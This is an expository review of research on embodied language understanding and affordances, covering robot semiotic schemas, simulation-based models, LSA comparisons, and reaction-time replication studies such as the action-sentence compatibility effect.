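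The framework grew out of work on Ripley, a robot arm with seven joints, two cameras and touch sensors in its gripper, which handled objects on a round table in response to spoken requests. A semiotic schema is a network of beliefs connected by sensing, acting and sorting into categories. The one for a cup works roughly like this:

1. Look at location L, and expect a region with the shape of a cup.
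2. Reach to L, and expect to touch something.
3. Close the gripper, and expect a stable grip.
4. Move the gripper, and expect the object to arrive at the new location.

If an expectation fails, the robot has reason to lower its confidence that a cup is there. The same belief about L guides the cameras and the hand, so what the robot learns by touch corrects where it looks. The robot can also use the schema to decide how to resolve uncertainty. A circular patch might be a ball, a disc or a can seen from above. These would look different from the side, so the robot should look from there.

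Words are linked to parts of these networks. "Soft" and "hard" are linked to the resistance the gripper meets as it closes, and "long" to the ratio of an object's width to its height. A photograph on the table has nearly the same schema as an object the robot can pick up, except that reaching for the photograph is expected to fail.

In Roy's model, affordances are part of what an object is for the robot, Ripley. In VoxML, somebody defines a cup and then attaches "can be grasped" to it, whereas Ripley's representation of a cup consists largely of what it expects to happen when it looks, reaches and grips. This is close to Gibson's idea, because a robot with a different gripper would need different expectations. But Roy admits that the schema leaves out the main function of cups, which is to hold other things. Negation is also a problem, because the robot builds a structure for each thing it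 believes is present, and "there are no cups here" gives it nothing to build. Roy replies that people also reason badly about negative statements. There is some evidence for this, but people seldom have trouble with this one.

### Sentences that change what can happen

In *Ecological Semantics*, Tamari, Shahaf and colleagues (2020) noticed that many sentences, unlike the earlier examples, neither describe events nor ask for them. For example, "This bag can hold 20 kilograms" changes what will happen in the simulation if someone fills the bag.

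They start from a standard model of an agent in an environment. An indexing function I turns a text x into an initial state, the objects and where they are:

s₀ = I(x)

The affordances are the actions available in that state. A transition function T takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Running T on a whole series of actions a gives the final state:

s_final = T(s₀, a)

This puts the three steps of the Indexical Hypothesis into symbols. Many systems that follow instructions already fit the scheme. They receive a text and a goal g, and must find actions a for which T(I(x), a) = g. But their T is fixed in advance, for example as the rules for moving around a map. Tamari and colleagues let T change over time and divide actions into ordinary ones, which change the state, and "eco-actions", which change T.

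Their example is a shopper at a market whose plastic bag can hold 20 kilograms before it bursts. A watermelon weighs 10 kilograms. What happens if the shopper puts three in the bag? They write the answer as a program in Inform7, a language for text adventure games whose code reads like English. It has three parts:

- General knowledge: everything has a weight, a container usually breaks above 5 kilograms, and it bursts when its contents weigh more than its limit.
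- Knowledge from the text: watermelons are portable and weigh 10 kilograms, this bag's limit is 20, and there are three watermelons and a bag at the fruit stall.
- Actions: take the watermelons and put them in the bag.

With one watermelon the load is 10 kilograms, and the bag holds. With two it is 20, exactly the limit, so the bag still holds. With three it is 30, and the bag bursts. Without the sentence about the bag, the usual limit of 5 kilograms would apply and the first watermelon would burst the bag. The sentence changes T, so the same action has a different result.

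Tamari and colleagues gave the problem to a language model that predicted whether one statement follows from another. It rated "The bag bursts" as very likely whether the shopper put in three watermelons, two, one or none. Language models have improved greatly since 2020 and now answer questions like this easily. The example is still useful because readers can inspect each step in the program and change one number to see exactly what depends on it.

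However, the program treats portability as a property of the watermelons alone, so a toddler in its market could pick up all three. An affordance in Gibson's sense would depend on the carrier's strength as well as the melon's weight. The example doesn't represent both, although Inform7 could.

### What people still write by hand

Each of these models depends on a good deal of knowledge that people supplied in advance. Some of that knowledge has been learned or measured in later work or in another part of the same project.

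| Model | Written by hand | Learned or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Executing schemas | the network for each action and its conditions | which kind of pushing goes with which use of "push" |
| ECG | schemas and most constructions | simple constructions for motion |
| VoxML | habitats, affordances and the steps of each verb | typical values for what a sentence leaves open |
| Semiotic schemas | the structure of each network | numerical settings, where standard statistics suffice |
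| Tamari and colleagues | the general rules and the example program | nothing yet; they propose collecting facts about objects from text |

David Bailey's 1997 program learned to connect verbs with settings of an action network. It learned separate senses of "push" for pushing a block and pushing a button, because the two actions need different hand postures. Nancy Chang's program learned constructions from things adults say to children, paired with descriptions of the situation. Like children, it learned patterns for particular verbs before general ones. Both programs started with the networks or schemas already built in and learned how words attach to them.

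The hand-written models have covered very little language. *Srinivas Sankara Narayanan* (2011), a blog post about Narayanan's dissertation, reports that the dissertation's program for understanding metaphor was evaluated on nine snippets of text totaling 116 words. *Language (Re)modelling* (2020), which is sympathetic to the approach, acknowledges that nobody built the construction-grammar systems in a form that would scale up easily. The models are best taken as showing that the theory is coherent enough to run as a program, and they provide little evidence that people understand language this way.

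*Embodied Language Grounding with 3D Visual Feature Representations* (Prabhudesai, Tung and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that relies much more on learning. The model turns a description such as "the tomato is to the left of the pot" into a three-dimensional scene. One neural network generates each object's appearance and size from the noun phrase, and another generates its position relative to an object already in the scene. A further network learns the format of the scenes by using images from a camera that moves around objects to predict the view from a new angle. This part of the training needs no language.

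The model can also reject descriptions. If a description puts one object left of a second, the second left of a third, and the third left of the first, the model tries new positions until it runs out of attempts, then classifies the scene as impossible. It also rejects positions in which two objects overlap too much. To test for this, it puts a box around each object and divides the volume the boxes share by the volume they cover together. A ratio above 0.1 counts as a collision. Two 10-centimetre cubes that overlap by 1 centimetre share 100 cubic centimetres out of 1,900, or about 0.05, which passes. If they overlap by 2 centimetres, the ratio is 200 out of 1,800, or about 0.11, and the model tries again.

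Prabhudesai and colleagues call this judging "affordability", but it concerns whether objects can be arranged in a certain way, and nobody in the scene acts. It also depends on a hand-written rule. A strict test on the boxes around objects would reject an apple in a bowl, because the apple's box lies inside the bowl's. VoxML avoids this mistake by marking objects such as bowls as hollow in their entries. Training also required computer-generated sentences with their grammatical structure marked, boxes around the objects, and links from each noun phrase to its box.

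Tamari and colleagues also suggested reducing the manual work by having AI systems write the rules of T as code that a simulator can run. That was a distant prospect in 2020, but language models now write programs far longer than the one about the watermelons. A model that writes such rules from what it has read still has to get the affordances right, including those that no text mentions.

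## Judgement experiments: which uses of objects make sense to readers

Glenberg and Robertson tested whether readers can judge uses of objects that they have probably never read about. They wrote short stories in which people used ordinary objects in unusual ways, some workable and some not. They chose the words so that Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a model that compares words by the passages they occur in, rated both kinds of use as equally related to the story. Readers who could still tell the workable uses from the unworkable ones had to be using information that LSA lacked.

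### A pillow full of leaves

In the first experiment, 24 psychology students read 18 stories, each with three possible endings. In one story, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip. As a substitute, she fills an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes, depending on the ending. Glenberg and Robertson called the ending with leaves "afforded" because a sweater filled with leaves could serve as a pillow. They called the ending with water "nonafforded" because that plan would fail, and the one with clothes "related" because it would also work but is more familiar.

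They used LSA to make two comparisons. The cosine between the whole ending and the story that led up to it averaged 0.42 for afforded endings and 0.43 for the other two kinds. The second comparison was between the two words that mattered most, such as "pillow" and "leaves". The students rated every ending from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible), and also rated how easily they could imagine it. These are the averages for students who rated sensibility first:

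| Ending | Cosine of the two key words | Sensibility | Ease of imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afforded (leaves) | 0.06 | 4.32 | 4.94 |
| Nonafforded (water) | 0.06 | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| Related (clothes) | 0.25 | 6.10 | 6.40 |

The three-point gap between leaves and water is very large for a seven-point scale, but the LSA cosines did not reflect it. They also did not predict which of the afforded endings readers would find most sensible. Ease of imagining predicted this very well, with a correlation of 0.96. That fits the idea that people judge a sentence by trying to simulate it, but the correlation would also arise if people found a scene easy to imagine because they had already decided it made sense.

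The order of the ratings is a little more informative. The gap in sensibility ratings was larger, at 3.65 points, among students who rated ease of imagining first, as one would expect if imagining a scene helps people judge it. However, this increase was only marginally significant when the analysis treated the students as the random sample.

Readers also preferred the clothes to the leaves, although both would make a pillow. Glenberg and Robertson attribute this to personal experience. Someone who wakes at the slightest noise may doubt that anyone could sleep on crackling leaves, and someone who has seen a newspaper tear in the wind may doubt that it would protect a face. This is plausible, but readers may also find familiar uses more sensible, and a distributional model can measure some of that familiarity.

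### The wrong tile

Water and matchbooks may just be silly things to put in a story. The students had also seen all three endings to each story, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast. To address both problems, the second experiment had forty new students read 17 stories with only one ending each, and it used every object in both a sensible ending and a senseless one.

In one story, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. She can't reach the ceiling, so she uses her broom to poke some gum off a ceiling tile. In another version, she gets down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off a floor tile. If the tiles are swapped, neither ending makes sense. Students who rated sensibility first gave the afforded endings an average of 5.34 and the nonafforded ones 2.25. The average cosines were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30.

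So the objects themselves were not the problem. But the tile example may not test affordances at all. Readers only need to know that floor tiles are on the floor to see that Kate won't reach one by poking her broom upwards. Marissa's pillow is a better test, because the words "water" and "sweater" don't contradict each other in this way. Glenberg and Robertson also admitted that some of the senseless endings could make sense under certain circumstances. For example, Kate could scrape a ceiling tile on her hands and knees if somebody had taken it down first.

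### "She booked the leg"

English speakers readily turn nouns into verbs. The linguists Eve and Herbert Clark collected more than 1,300 examples, including a BBC report in which marchers complained that spectators had "stoned and bottled" them. To understand "bottled" here, a listener has to think of a use for a bottle other than holding a drink.

The third experiment used such verbs with 42 students. In the afforded version of one story, Lori's new table slopes because one leg is too short, and she notices a pile of hardcover books in the corner. The story ends with "She booked the leg." In the other version, Lori is late for class and can't find her textbook. She runs to a table with a pile of books on it and bangs her leg on a chair, and the story ends with the same sentence. The students rated how sensible the last sentence was and paraphrased it. A paraphrase counted as correct if it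 gave the meaning the afforded story was meant to suggest, in this case that Lori put a book under the short leg.

| Verb | Story | Sensibility | Correct paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in use ("slimed") | afforded | 5.67 | 99% |
| Existing verb, new meaning ("booked") | afforded | 3.78 | 96% |
| | nonafforded | 2.29 | 13% |
| New verb ("magazined") | afforded | 4.12 | 96% |
| | nonafforded | 2.06 | 32% |

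"Magazined" came from a story about a man who rolls up his copy of *Newsweek* and waits for a fly to land. Readers explained it almost as accurately as "slimed", which they already knew. The low scores after nonafforded stories are harder to interpret, because a student who took "booked the leg" to mean "reserved the leg" got no credit, even if that was a reasonable guess. The sensibility ratings are therefore better evidence that these stories puzzled readers.

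LSA did worse than chance here. The two kinds of story again had nearly equal cosines with the last sentence. Among the 18 afforded stories, the cosines correlated at −0.55 with the readers' ratings, so the sentences with the highest cosines to their stories tended to be the ones readers found least sensible.

### What LSA's failure proves

Suppose someone picks out pairs of suitcases that are the same size but have different weights. A porter who lifts them can tell which suitcase in each pair is heavier, so the porter must be using something besides size. Size might still be useful for judging weight in general, and there are other ways to find out which suitcase is heavier, such as reading a label with the weight on it.

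Glenberg and Robertson chose endings that LSA could not distinguish. Their results show that readers use information that LSA lacks, but not that readers get this information from their bodies. The results also leave open whether a better model could extract it from text.

Glenberg and Robertson considered whether LSA had failed for some trivial reason. It might have kept the wrong number of dimensions, so they recalculated the cosines for two of the stories. With 50 dimensions instead of 419, the cosine rose from 0.58 to 0.91 for Marissa's leaves and from 0.55 to 0.85 for her water, so the two stayed in the same order and close together. LSA might also have been trained on unsuitable texts, so they switched to a collection of encyclopedia articles, several of which discuss classical conditioning. They compared two continuations of a sentence introducing that procedure, one about pairing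 two types of stimuli and one about pairing "two types of Pavlov". The cosine was 0.36 for the sensible continuation and 0.38 for the nonsensical one.

The "two types of Pavlov" example is damaging to LSA, but it also weakens the case for affordances, because readers don't need a body to see that the phrase is nonsense. LSA failed on it because it averages the words in a sentence without taking into account how they fit together, and it may have failed on the sweater full of water for the same reason.

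### Knowledge, puzzles and Burgess's reply

A sceptic could say that the students had learned at some point that leaves can fill a pillow and that newspapers can keep off the wind, and were just drawing on that knowledge. Glenberg and Robertson agreed that people know such things, but doubted that people had learned them from cases like those in the stories. They had tried to invent uses that they had rarely or never come across themselves, and they thought that nobody asked what "pillow" brings to mind would answer "leaves". Judging by the cosine of 0.06, the key words also hardly ever occur in similar contexts.

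These points count against the idea that readers remembered the particular use. They do not answer Weiskopf's argument about format, because readers could still have worked out whether the use made sense from general facts, such as that sweaters leak. The cosine is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies on LSA to detect whether two words are related, and the experiments have shown how much LSA misses.

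Another possibility is that the students treated each ending as a puzzle ("How could a newspaper stop the wind?") and solved it deliberately, which people do not normally do when they read. Glenberg and Robertson thought that the afforded endings felt as easy to read as the familiar ones. They had some evidence for this from a further experiment, in which people read sentences like the one about the leaves as fast as sentences like the one about the clothes. This is a good answer for ordinary reading, since solving a puzzle should take time, but people who have to rate a sentence from 1 to 7 may well stop and think about it.

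Curt Burgess had a particular interest in the dispute. With Kevin Lund, he had developed Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL), a distributional model that counts which words occur within ten words of each other. Glenberg and Robertson had rejected HAL along with LSA, although they calculated cosines only for LSA. The *Journal of Memory and Language* printed his answer directly after their article. Burgess (2000), in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*, made two objections:

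- The comparison was unfair. The students brought suitable experience to the task, but nobody had given the model the experience it would need for such a test.
- LSA is a model of how the mind represents meanings. It is not a model of what the mind does with them, so it is a mistake to test it on a task that requires processing.

The second objection is reasonable for HAL, which Burgess had always presented as a theory of word meaning that needed additions before it could deal with sentences. It is less reasonable for LSA. As Glenberg and Robertson pointed out, Landauer had written that LSA also models how word meanings combine, and he and his colleagues had used it to measure the coherence between successive sentences.

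The meaning of the first objection depends on what experience the model lacked. If it lacked experience of handling sweaters and leaves, Burgess had conceded the main point, that text is not enough. If it only needed more text or more suitable text, the objection is a testable prediction. Glenberg and Robertson replied in advance that most of the words in their first two experiments had their ordinary meanings, and that a theory of language has to cover new situations because people can deal with them. That demand is reasonable, but a model could fail to meet it because it is a poor model, not because it learns from text. When Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the first experiment in *Distributional Semantics Still Can’t Account for Affordances*, 123 new readers gave the same pattern of ratings, and GPT-3, a language model trained on text, also separated the afforded endings from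 the nonafforded ones to some extent.

### How grammar helps to choose an affordance

The Indexical Hypothesis says that syntax guides the combination of affordances, and the experiments so far hardly tested this. Kaschak and Glenberg (2000), in *Constructing Meaning*, did so with verbs such as "to crutch". It has no settled meaning as a verb that takes an object, so any difference between two sentences that use it must come from somewhere else. They compared pairs like this one:

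- "Lyn crutched Tom her apple so he wouldn't starve."
- "Lyn crutched her apple so Tom wouldn't starve."

Students picked the first type of sentence 80% of the time when asked which more strongly implied that Tom got the apple, but only 4% of the time when asked which implied that Lyn did something to the apple. The pattern of verb, recipient and thing suggests a transfer even when the verb is new.

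The effect was smaller when other students read a story before writing paraphrases. They described a successful transfer in 65% of cases after the first pattern and in 52% after the second. Evidently the stories had already suggested a transfer, and the grammar only strengthened that suggestion.

Readers can tell from the grammar that Tom ends up with the apple, but not how a crutch gets it to him. Kaschak and Glenberg thought that readers work this out from the crutch's affordances, and their third experiment measured what happens when the affordances are missing. In the story, an assistant named Rachel has to deliver three boxes of mail that are too big for her to carry, and she notices an office chair. The chair either has four good wheels or is missing four wheels. In the last sentence, Rachel either "brought" the scientist his mail or "chaired" it to him.

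The 36 students in this experiment read the sentences with "chaired" in 3.21 seconds on average when the chair could roll and in 4.31 seconds when it could not. The sentences with "brought" took 2.37 and 2.83 seconds. The missing wheels therefore slowed reading by 1.10 seconds when the verb depended on the chair and by only 0.46 seconds when it did not. The difference between these two delays was significant across students but not quite across stories, of which there were only 12. Reading times are useful here because the students slowed down without being asked whether the sentences made sense.

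In the last experiment, a crutch served a different purpose in each of two stories. In one, Lyn uses it to hit an apple, as a baseball player would. In the other, she and Tom are in neighbouring prison cells, and she uses it to push a piece of apple through a crack in a three-foot-thick wall. After the story, students had to say as quickly as possible whether a statement such as "The crutch is sturdy" or "The crutch is long" was true. They took 2.37 seconds when the statement named the feature that the action required, and 2.74 seconds when it named the feature that mattered in the other story. They were also slower to judge statements that matched people's most common association, such as that crutches help with injuries, taking 2.96 seconds against 2.38 for the required feature.

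Some of these statements were faulty. For example, "The mouse can eat cheese" is false if the story is about a toy mouse. Kaschak and Glenberg therefore repeated the analysis without the half of the stories that had caused the most errors. Readers still responded faster to the required feature than to the one from the other story, but its advantage over the common association was now only marginally significant.

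The results are good evidence that readers select the features of an object that an action requires, but weaker evidence about how they do it. Readers of the prison story have already learned that the wall is too wide for Lyn's arm, so anyone who followed the story would think of length, whether they simulated the pushing or reasoned that a thick wall needs a long tool.

### Bicycles without names

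Glenberg and Robertson had compared people with a model of text. In *Constraint on covariation*, Glenberg and Mehta (2008) gave people the model's task of learning which symbols go together without knowing what they stand for, then tested whether they could work out what the symbols meant.

Over several weeks, the researchers recorded 102 two-wheeled vehicles around their campus, including road bikes, mopeds and motorcycles. They noted which of 29 features each one had, such as whether it was noisy or needed keys. They represented each feature on a computer screen as a small, round, unlabelled button. When a student called up a particular moped, the buttons for its features lit up. The students studied these patterns for about half an hour on average, until they could pass two tests of which buttons belonged together.

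The students then had to say what they had been studying, choosing from six options that included two-wheeled vehicles, mammals and celestial objects. Only 5% chose correctly, compared with 12% of a control group who had not studied the patterns and were guessing. Glenberg and Mehta next revealed the subject and the names of 24 of the 29 features. The students were still no better than the guessers at working out whether the remaining symbols went with motorised or human-powered vehicles. In a second experiment, 14 of the features had labels from the start, which made the task more like reading a text with some unknown words. This did not help either. For the unnamed vehicles, 59% of the students' choices were in the right class, compared with 62% of the guessers'.

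But had the students learned the patterns well enough? To pass a test they needed 9 correct answers out of 12, and each question had two possible answers. A person who guesses will reach 9 about 7% of the time:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.073

In the first experiment, students needed about eight attempts on average to pass the test on features. A guesser has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.927⁸) of passing at least once in eight attempts. In the second experiment, students scored 9.32 on average when they passed, and guessers who passed would average 9.31. The students needed fewer attempts than guessers would, and they did better on the test of categories, so they had learned something. But they may have learned too little in half an hour with a screen of buttons for the result to be evidence against a model that learns from tens of thousands of articles.

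Glenberg and Mehta accept that patterns of words and meanings go together, but they think the meanings give rise to the patterns. "Cow" and "bovine" occur in similar texts because they mean similar things. On their view, such patterns help people learn by prompting them to build a simulation. Someone who hears that a hare is like a rabbit with long back legs can imagine the animal and conclude that it runs fast.

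A distributional model can do something similar if it starts with some perceptual data. A 2012 model stored how each word is used in text and, for some words, a list of perceptual features. It estimated the missing lists from those of words with similar uses, so it could have given "hare" many of the features of "rabbit". With these estimated features, it reproduced the pattern in Glenberg and Robertson's ratings without having a body or acting on anything. This supports their claim that LSA was missing perceptual information, but it counts against their stronger claim that no system of arbitrary symbols could make the distinction. People had listed the model's perceptual features in words, so a model trained on enough text might find much of the same information there.

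## Reaction-time and brain studies: do readers simulate the actions they read about?

Ratings show what readers conclude about a story, but not how they reach that conclusion. A reader who thinks a sweater filled with leaves would make a better pillow than one filled with water may have simulated lying on both, or may simply know that water would leak out. Psychologists therefore tried to detect simulation as it happened. They reasoned that if people use their motor system to understand a sentence about a movement, the sentence should make the same movement easier and the opposite one harder.

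### Reaching for a near or a far button

In 2002 Glenberg and Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described a transfer towards the reader ("Courtney handed you the notebook"), some a transfer away from the reader ("You handed Courtney the notebook"), and some were nonsense. People answered yes by moving a hand to a button near the body or to one farther away, and the yes and no buttons switched places halfway through. If readers simulate receiving the notebook, they should answer faster when the yes button is near the body.

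In the original study's first experiment, 35 people responded faster when the direction of their movement matched the direction described in the sentence. The effect was 155 milliseconds, on an average response time of about 1,766. That is nearly 9%, roughly what people gain in recognising a word when a related word comes before it. A second experiment found an effect of 170 milliseconds. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021), which gives these figures, later repeated the test on a much larger scale.

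Other researchers found similar effects with different movements. In one experiment, people turned a knob faster when the direction matched the rotation described in the sentence, such as screwing in a light bulb. Zwaan, van der Stoep and colleagues (*Language Comprehension in the Balance*, 2012) had people answer by leaning sideways on a balance board, and found that sentences about forward or backward movement altered the path of the lean.

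Even a solid effect of this kind would provide only limited support for the Indexical Hypothesis, because the experiment tests whether readers simulate the direction of a movement, not whether they work out what a notebook allows a person to do. Glenberg and Kaschak would have predicted the same result if Courtney had handed over a pen or a pizza instead.

It is also unclear what readers would be simulating. *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the “Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect”* (Greco, 2021) describes two studies that separated the direction of a movement from its goal. In *Action-Sentence Compatibility*, pressing a button near the body could light up a target far away on a screen, and the effect depended more on where people wanted something to happen than on which way their hand moved. The other study used American Sign Language. When someone signs "open the drawer" to a viewer, the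 viewer sees the signer's hands move away, although opening a drawer means pulling it towards oneself. The effect followed the meaning of the sign. Both results fit Glenberg's view that meaning involves goals, but they make the simulation less bodily than the phrase "motor simulation" suggests.

### Eighteen laboratories

Doubts about the effect had built up by the time Morey and colleagues organised their replication. Papesh had published nine experiments, of which eight failed, including two close copies of the original. Several members of Morey's team knew of unpublished failures, some of them their own. The team included Glenberg, Kaschak and other well-known supporters of simulation, such as Rolf Zwaan and Benjamin Bergen. The team registered its methods and analysis in advance, so nobody could choose a more favourable analysis after seeing the data.

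Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 people and analysed the results of 1,278. Participants held down a key and listened to a sentence while a grey or black square told them which of two other keys meant yes. If the sentence made sense, they let go and reached for that key. If it did not, they kept holding. The important measure was the time from the start of the sentence until they let go. These are the averages, in milliseconds, for the twelve laboratories that tested native English speakers:

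| | Reach towards the body | Reach away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about movement towards the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence about movement away from the listener | 1,941 | 1,942 |

People were slightly faster with the first kind of sentence whichever way they had to reach. That is not a compatibility effect, which would make the matching combinations faster than the mismatching ones. To check, add up each pair:

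mismatching: 1,929 + 1,941 = 3,870

matching: 1,928 + 1,942 = 3,870

Allowing for chance, the average effect in the full analysis was within about 12 milliseconds of zero. The team had agreed beforehand to treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as uninteresting, and to count only an effect over 100 milliseconds as agreeing with the earlier literature. Six further laboratories tested fluent speakers of English as a second language and also found no effect, although they had to discard many sentences because of errors. No single laboratory found a significant effect.

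Morey and colleagues concluded that the result undermines confidence in this type of experiment but does not affect other kinds of evidence for simulation. This is a fair reading, but the effect had been among the most frequently cited evidence for the theory, and the replication was far better than the studies that had supported it.

Greco had meanwhile run six experiments in which people moved sentences up or down a screen with a mouse, to test whether the effect would survive in a task that involved direction but hardly any arm movement. None of the six showed the effect. The lack of a real reach may not explain this, because Morey's participants did reach and showed no effect either. Greco started the experiments in 2013 but held them back for years because the results were not significant. Withholding such results makes the published evidence for an effect look stronger than it is.

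### Two peaks

Two years later, Glenberg and eleven co-authors defended the effect in *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo et al., 2023). They accept that the replication had enough participants to detect even a small effect, but argue that the average hides differences between people. In almost every laboratory, the distribution of individual scores had two peaks, one above zero and one below. Perhaps some people showed the usual effect and others showed its reverse, so the two groups cancelled out.

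They attribute the result to timing. A meta-analysis they cite found a small positive effect when people responded soon after the sentence (d = 0.21, where d is the average effect divided by a standard deviation) and a reversed effect after a longer delay (d = −0.14). Participants in the replication had to decide on each trial whether to respond and which way to reach, while listening to speech. Some may have prepared the reach before attending to the sentence, and others may have done the opposite.

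This could be right, but there is a duller explanation for the two bulges. Each participant heard a given sentence in only one of four combinations of sentence direction and response. The recordings lasted from about 1.0 to 2.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of 212 milliseconds, and the clock started when the recording did. Suppose one person hears 20 sentences in matching combinations and 20 in mismatching ones. By chance alone, the average lengths of the two sets will typically differ by about

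212 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 67 milliseconds

A person whose matching sentences happened to be long would seem to show a reversed effect, while someone who heard the same sentences in the other combinations would seem to show a positive one. Because there were only four lists of sentences, many people shared each bias, and their scores would cluster on either side of zero even if nobody simulated the actions. This probably explains the two peaks. Morey and colleagues also saw signs that differences between sentences made the effect unreliable.

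Testing the same people again with different sentences would help to show whether the peaks come from lasting differences in how people approach the task or from the sentences. If the differences are lasting, most people who showed a positive effect should show one again, but if the sentences are responsible, the sign of a person's first effect should not predict the sign of the second.

The complaint that the procedure was complicated is weaker. Morey's team adapted the procedure from a 2006 study that Kaschak himself co-wrote, and chose it partly because they thought many laboratories could run it easily.

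Körner and colleagues also cite a success, two large experiments in which people learned invented words from definitions. Some learned that a "mende" was a head with a net of electrodes implanted in it, and others that it was an artificial foot. They then judged sentences such as "You scratch your mende" by moving a hand up or down, and were faster when the movement matched the position of the body part. If this result holds, words can produce such effects even when people have learned them only from other words. That would fit both the simulation theory and the view that language supplies much of the knowledge.

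The effects in these two experiments were small, with d at 0.14 and 0.15. If d compares the average effect with the spread of individual people's effects, detecting an effect of 0.14 four times out of five takes about (2.8 / 0.14)² = 400 people, more than ten times as many as the 35 in the first 2002 experiment. An experiment with 35 people would detect it about one time in eight, so either the 2002 effect was unusually large for reasons that nobody has identified, or luck played a part. Small effects would also support a more modest claim than the original one.

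### Who is pulling whom?

The wording of a sentence may also matter. The word "you" gives the reader an obvious place in the scene, but a reader of "Wang Qiang pulled Xu Wen back" could imagine being either person or watching from the side. Cai, Qi and Fan (2025), in *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension*, tested Chinese students on such sentences. The yes and no keys lay in a line running either away from the body or from left to right.

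| Students recruited | Sentences | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | a person acts on a thing ("received the food") | near–far line, but only when yes was the near key |
| 124 | a person acts on another person | left–right line, with both keys |
| 64 | a person acts on another person, after a task that encouraged the viewpoint of the one acting | near–far line, but only when yes was the far key |
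| the same 64 | the same, after a task that encouraged the viewpoint of the one acted on | near–far line, reversed, but only when yes was the near key |

Cai and colleagues think that readers of the second kind of sentence imagine the action from the side, with the person who acts on the left, following the direction of reading. Pulling would then be a movement to the left and pushing a movement to the right. The idea is appealing and would explain why earlier third-person experiments gave conflicting results.

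The evidence for it is thin, however. In the first two experiments, each combination of key layout and yes key had only about 30 people, and each person saw ten sentences of each type. Cai and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect a medium-sized effect, which is optimistic given the replication. The effects that appeared with only one key are hard to interpret because the "towards" and "away" sentences used different verbs, and some verbs may just take longer to read. If forward, sideways and reversed effects can all count as signs of simulation, the theory also risks being impossible to disprove. Researchers could avoid this by predicting each effect beforehand and then repeating the experiment with several hundred people.

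### Eagles, pencils and eggs

A second type of experiment looks for signs that readers simulate seeing rather than moving. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, which is critical of simulation theories, describes this method as the other high-profile attempt to measure simulation. People read a sentence, look at a picture and say whether the sentence mentioned the pictured object. Robert Stanfield and Rolf Zwaan introduced the method in 2001 to study orientation. For example, a sentence about a pencil in a cup implies that the pencil is roughly upright, while a sentence about a pencil in a drawer implies that it lies flat. The correct answer is yes for both pictures of the pencil, so a reader who had stored only the word "pencil" would have no reason to answer faster for either one. Stanfield and Zwaan found that people answered faster when the picture matched the implied orientation.

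Zwaan and other colleagues then found a similar effect for shape. After reading "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky", people recognised a picture of an eagle faster if its wings were outstretched than if they were folded. The reverse held when the sentence put the eagle in its nest.

Zwaan and Pecher (2012), in *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension*, tested these two effects again online and found both, with a larger effect for shape. For colour, the original studies had found faster answers when the picture did not match the sentence, but Zwaan and Pecher found the opposite. They took all these results as support for simulation, but a theory that can accommodate a colour effect in either direction predicts little about colour.

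The largest test concerned only orientation. In *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025), Chen, Buchanan and colleagues tested nearly 4,000 people and found no compelling evidence that a matching orientation speeds up the answer. Skill at mentally rotating objects did not predict who would show an advantage either. In their 2023 abstract, Chen and colleagues wrote that the results did not support current theories of mental simulation, but in the published 2025 abstract they said only that they would discuss the implications. The result counts against the idea that readers routinely picture objects in detail. It also poses a difficulty for affordances, since a hand has to approach an upright pencil differently from one that is lying down.

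The evidence for colour has, surprisingly, been stronger lately. In earlier experiments, the correct answer was usually yes when the picture matched, so people might have learned to treat a match as a hint. Van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues (2024) removed this hint in *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers* by adding trials in which the colour matched but the correct answer was no. Both native and non-native speakers still responded faster and more accurately when the colour matched.

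In *Sentence-based mental simulations*, Schütt, Dudschig and colleagues (2022) explain a different weakness of the shape effect. The words "eagle" and "sky" might bring outstretched wings to mind without the reader working out what the sentence means. In one experiment, people who read that the eagle was *not* in the sky still responded faster to outstretched wings. Lists of words can produce similar effects.

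Schütt and colleagues therefore used sentences such as "The egg was in the fridge as Mary ate." "Fridge" suggests an egg in its shell and "ate" suggests a peeled one, so readers need the whole sentence to know which is meant. People recognised the egg in its shell faster than a peeled one. They did so even with the order "As Mary ate the egg was in the fridge," which can briefly make a reader think that Mary ate the egg. These results are better evidence that readers combine words into a scene. Another study, *How are mental simulations updated across sentences?*, found that when an object changes shape in a story, the final shape is more active in readers' minds than the earlier one.

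Someone who knows that eggs in a fridge usually have shells could expect the right picture without simulating anything while reading. Also, the experiment concerns how an egg looks, and readers who picture its shell have not necessarily worked out that they could crack it.

### Writing with a pencil and picking it up

Daniel Bub and Michael Masson studied affordances more directly by looking at hand actions. They distinguished between using an object for its purpose and merely lifting or holding it, which often require different hand postures. According to Schütt and colleagues, people in one experiment read a sentence such as "David wrote with the pencil" or "Bert picked up the pencil". They then saw a picture of the pencil, followed by a cue to make a hand action they had practised.

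When the cue came after 300 milliseconds, people were quicker to make either of the two actions that suit a pencil than an unrelated one, whichever sentence they had read. After 750 milliseconds, they were quicker only for the action that fitted the sentence. This looks very much like the selection Glenberg and Robertson described, in which a reader starts with several actions the pencil affords and the sentence narrows them down.

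People were looking at a picture of a pencil during the delay, so the first stage may show that seeing a pencil prepares the hand, as Gibson would have expected, rather than that reading about one does. The second stage does depend on the sentence, but Schütt and colleagues point out that the words "wrote" and "pencil" might together call up a writing grip without any further work by the reader.

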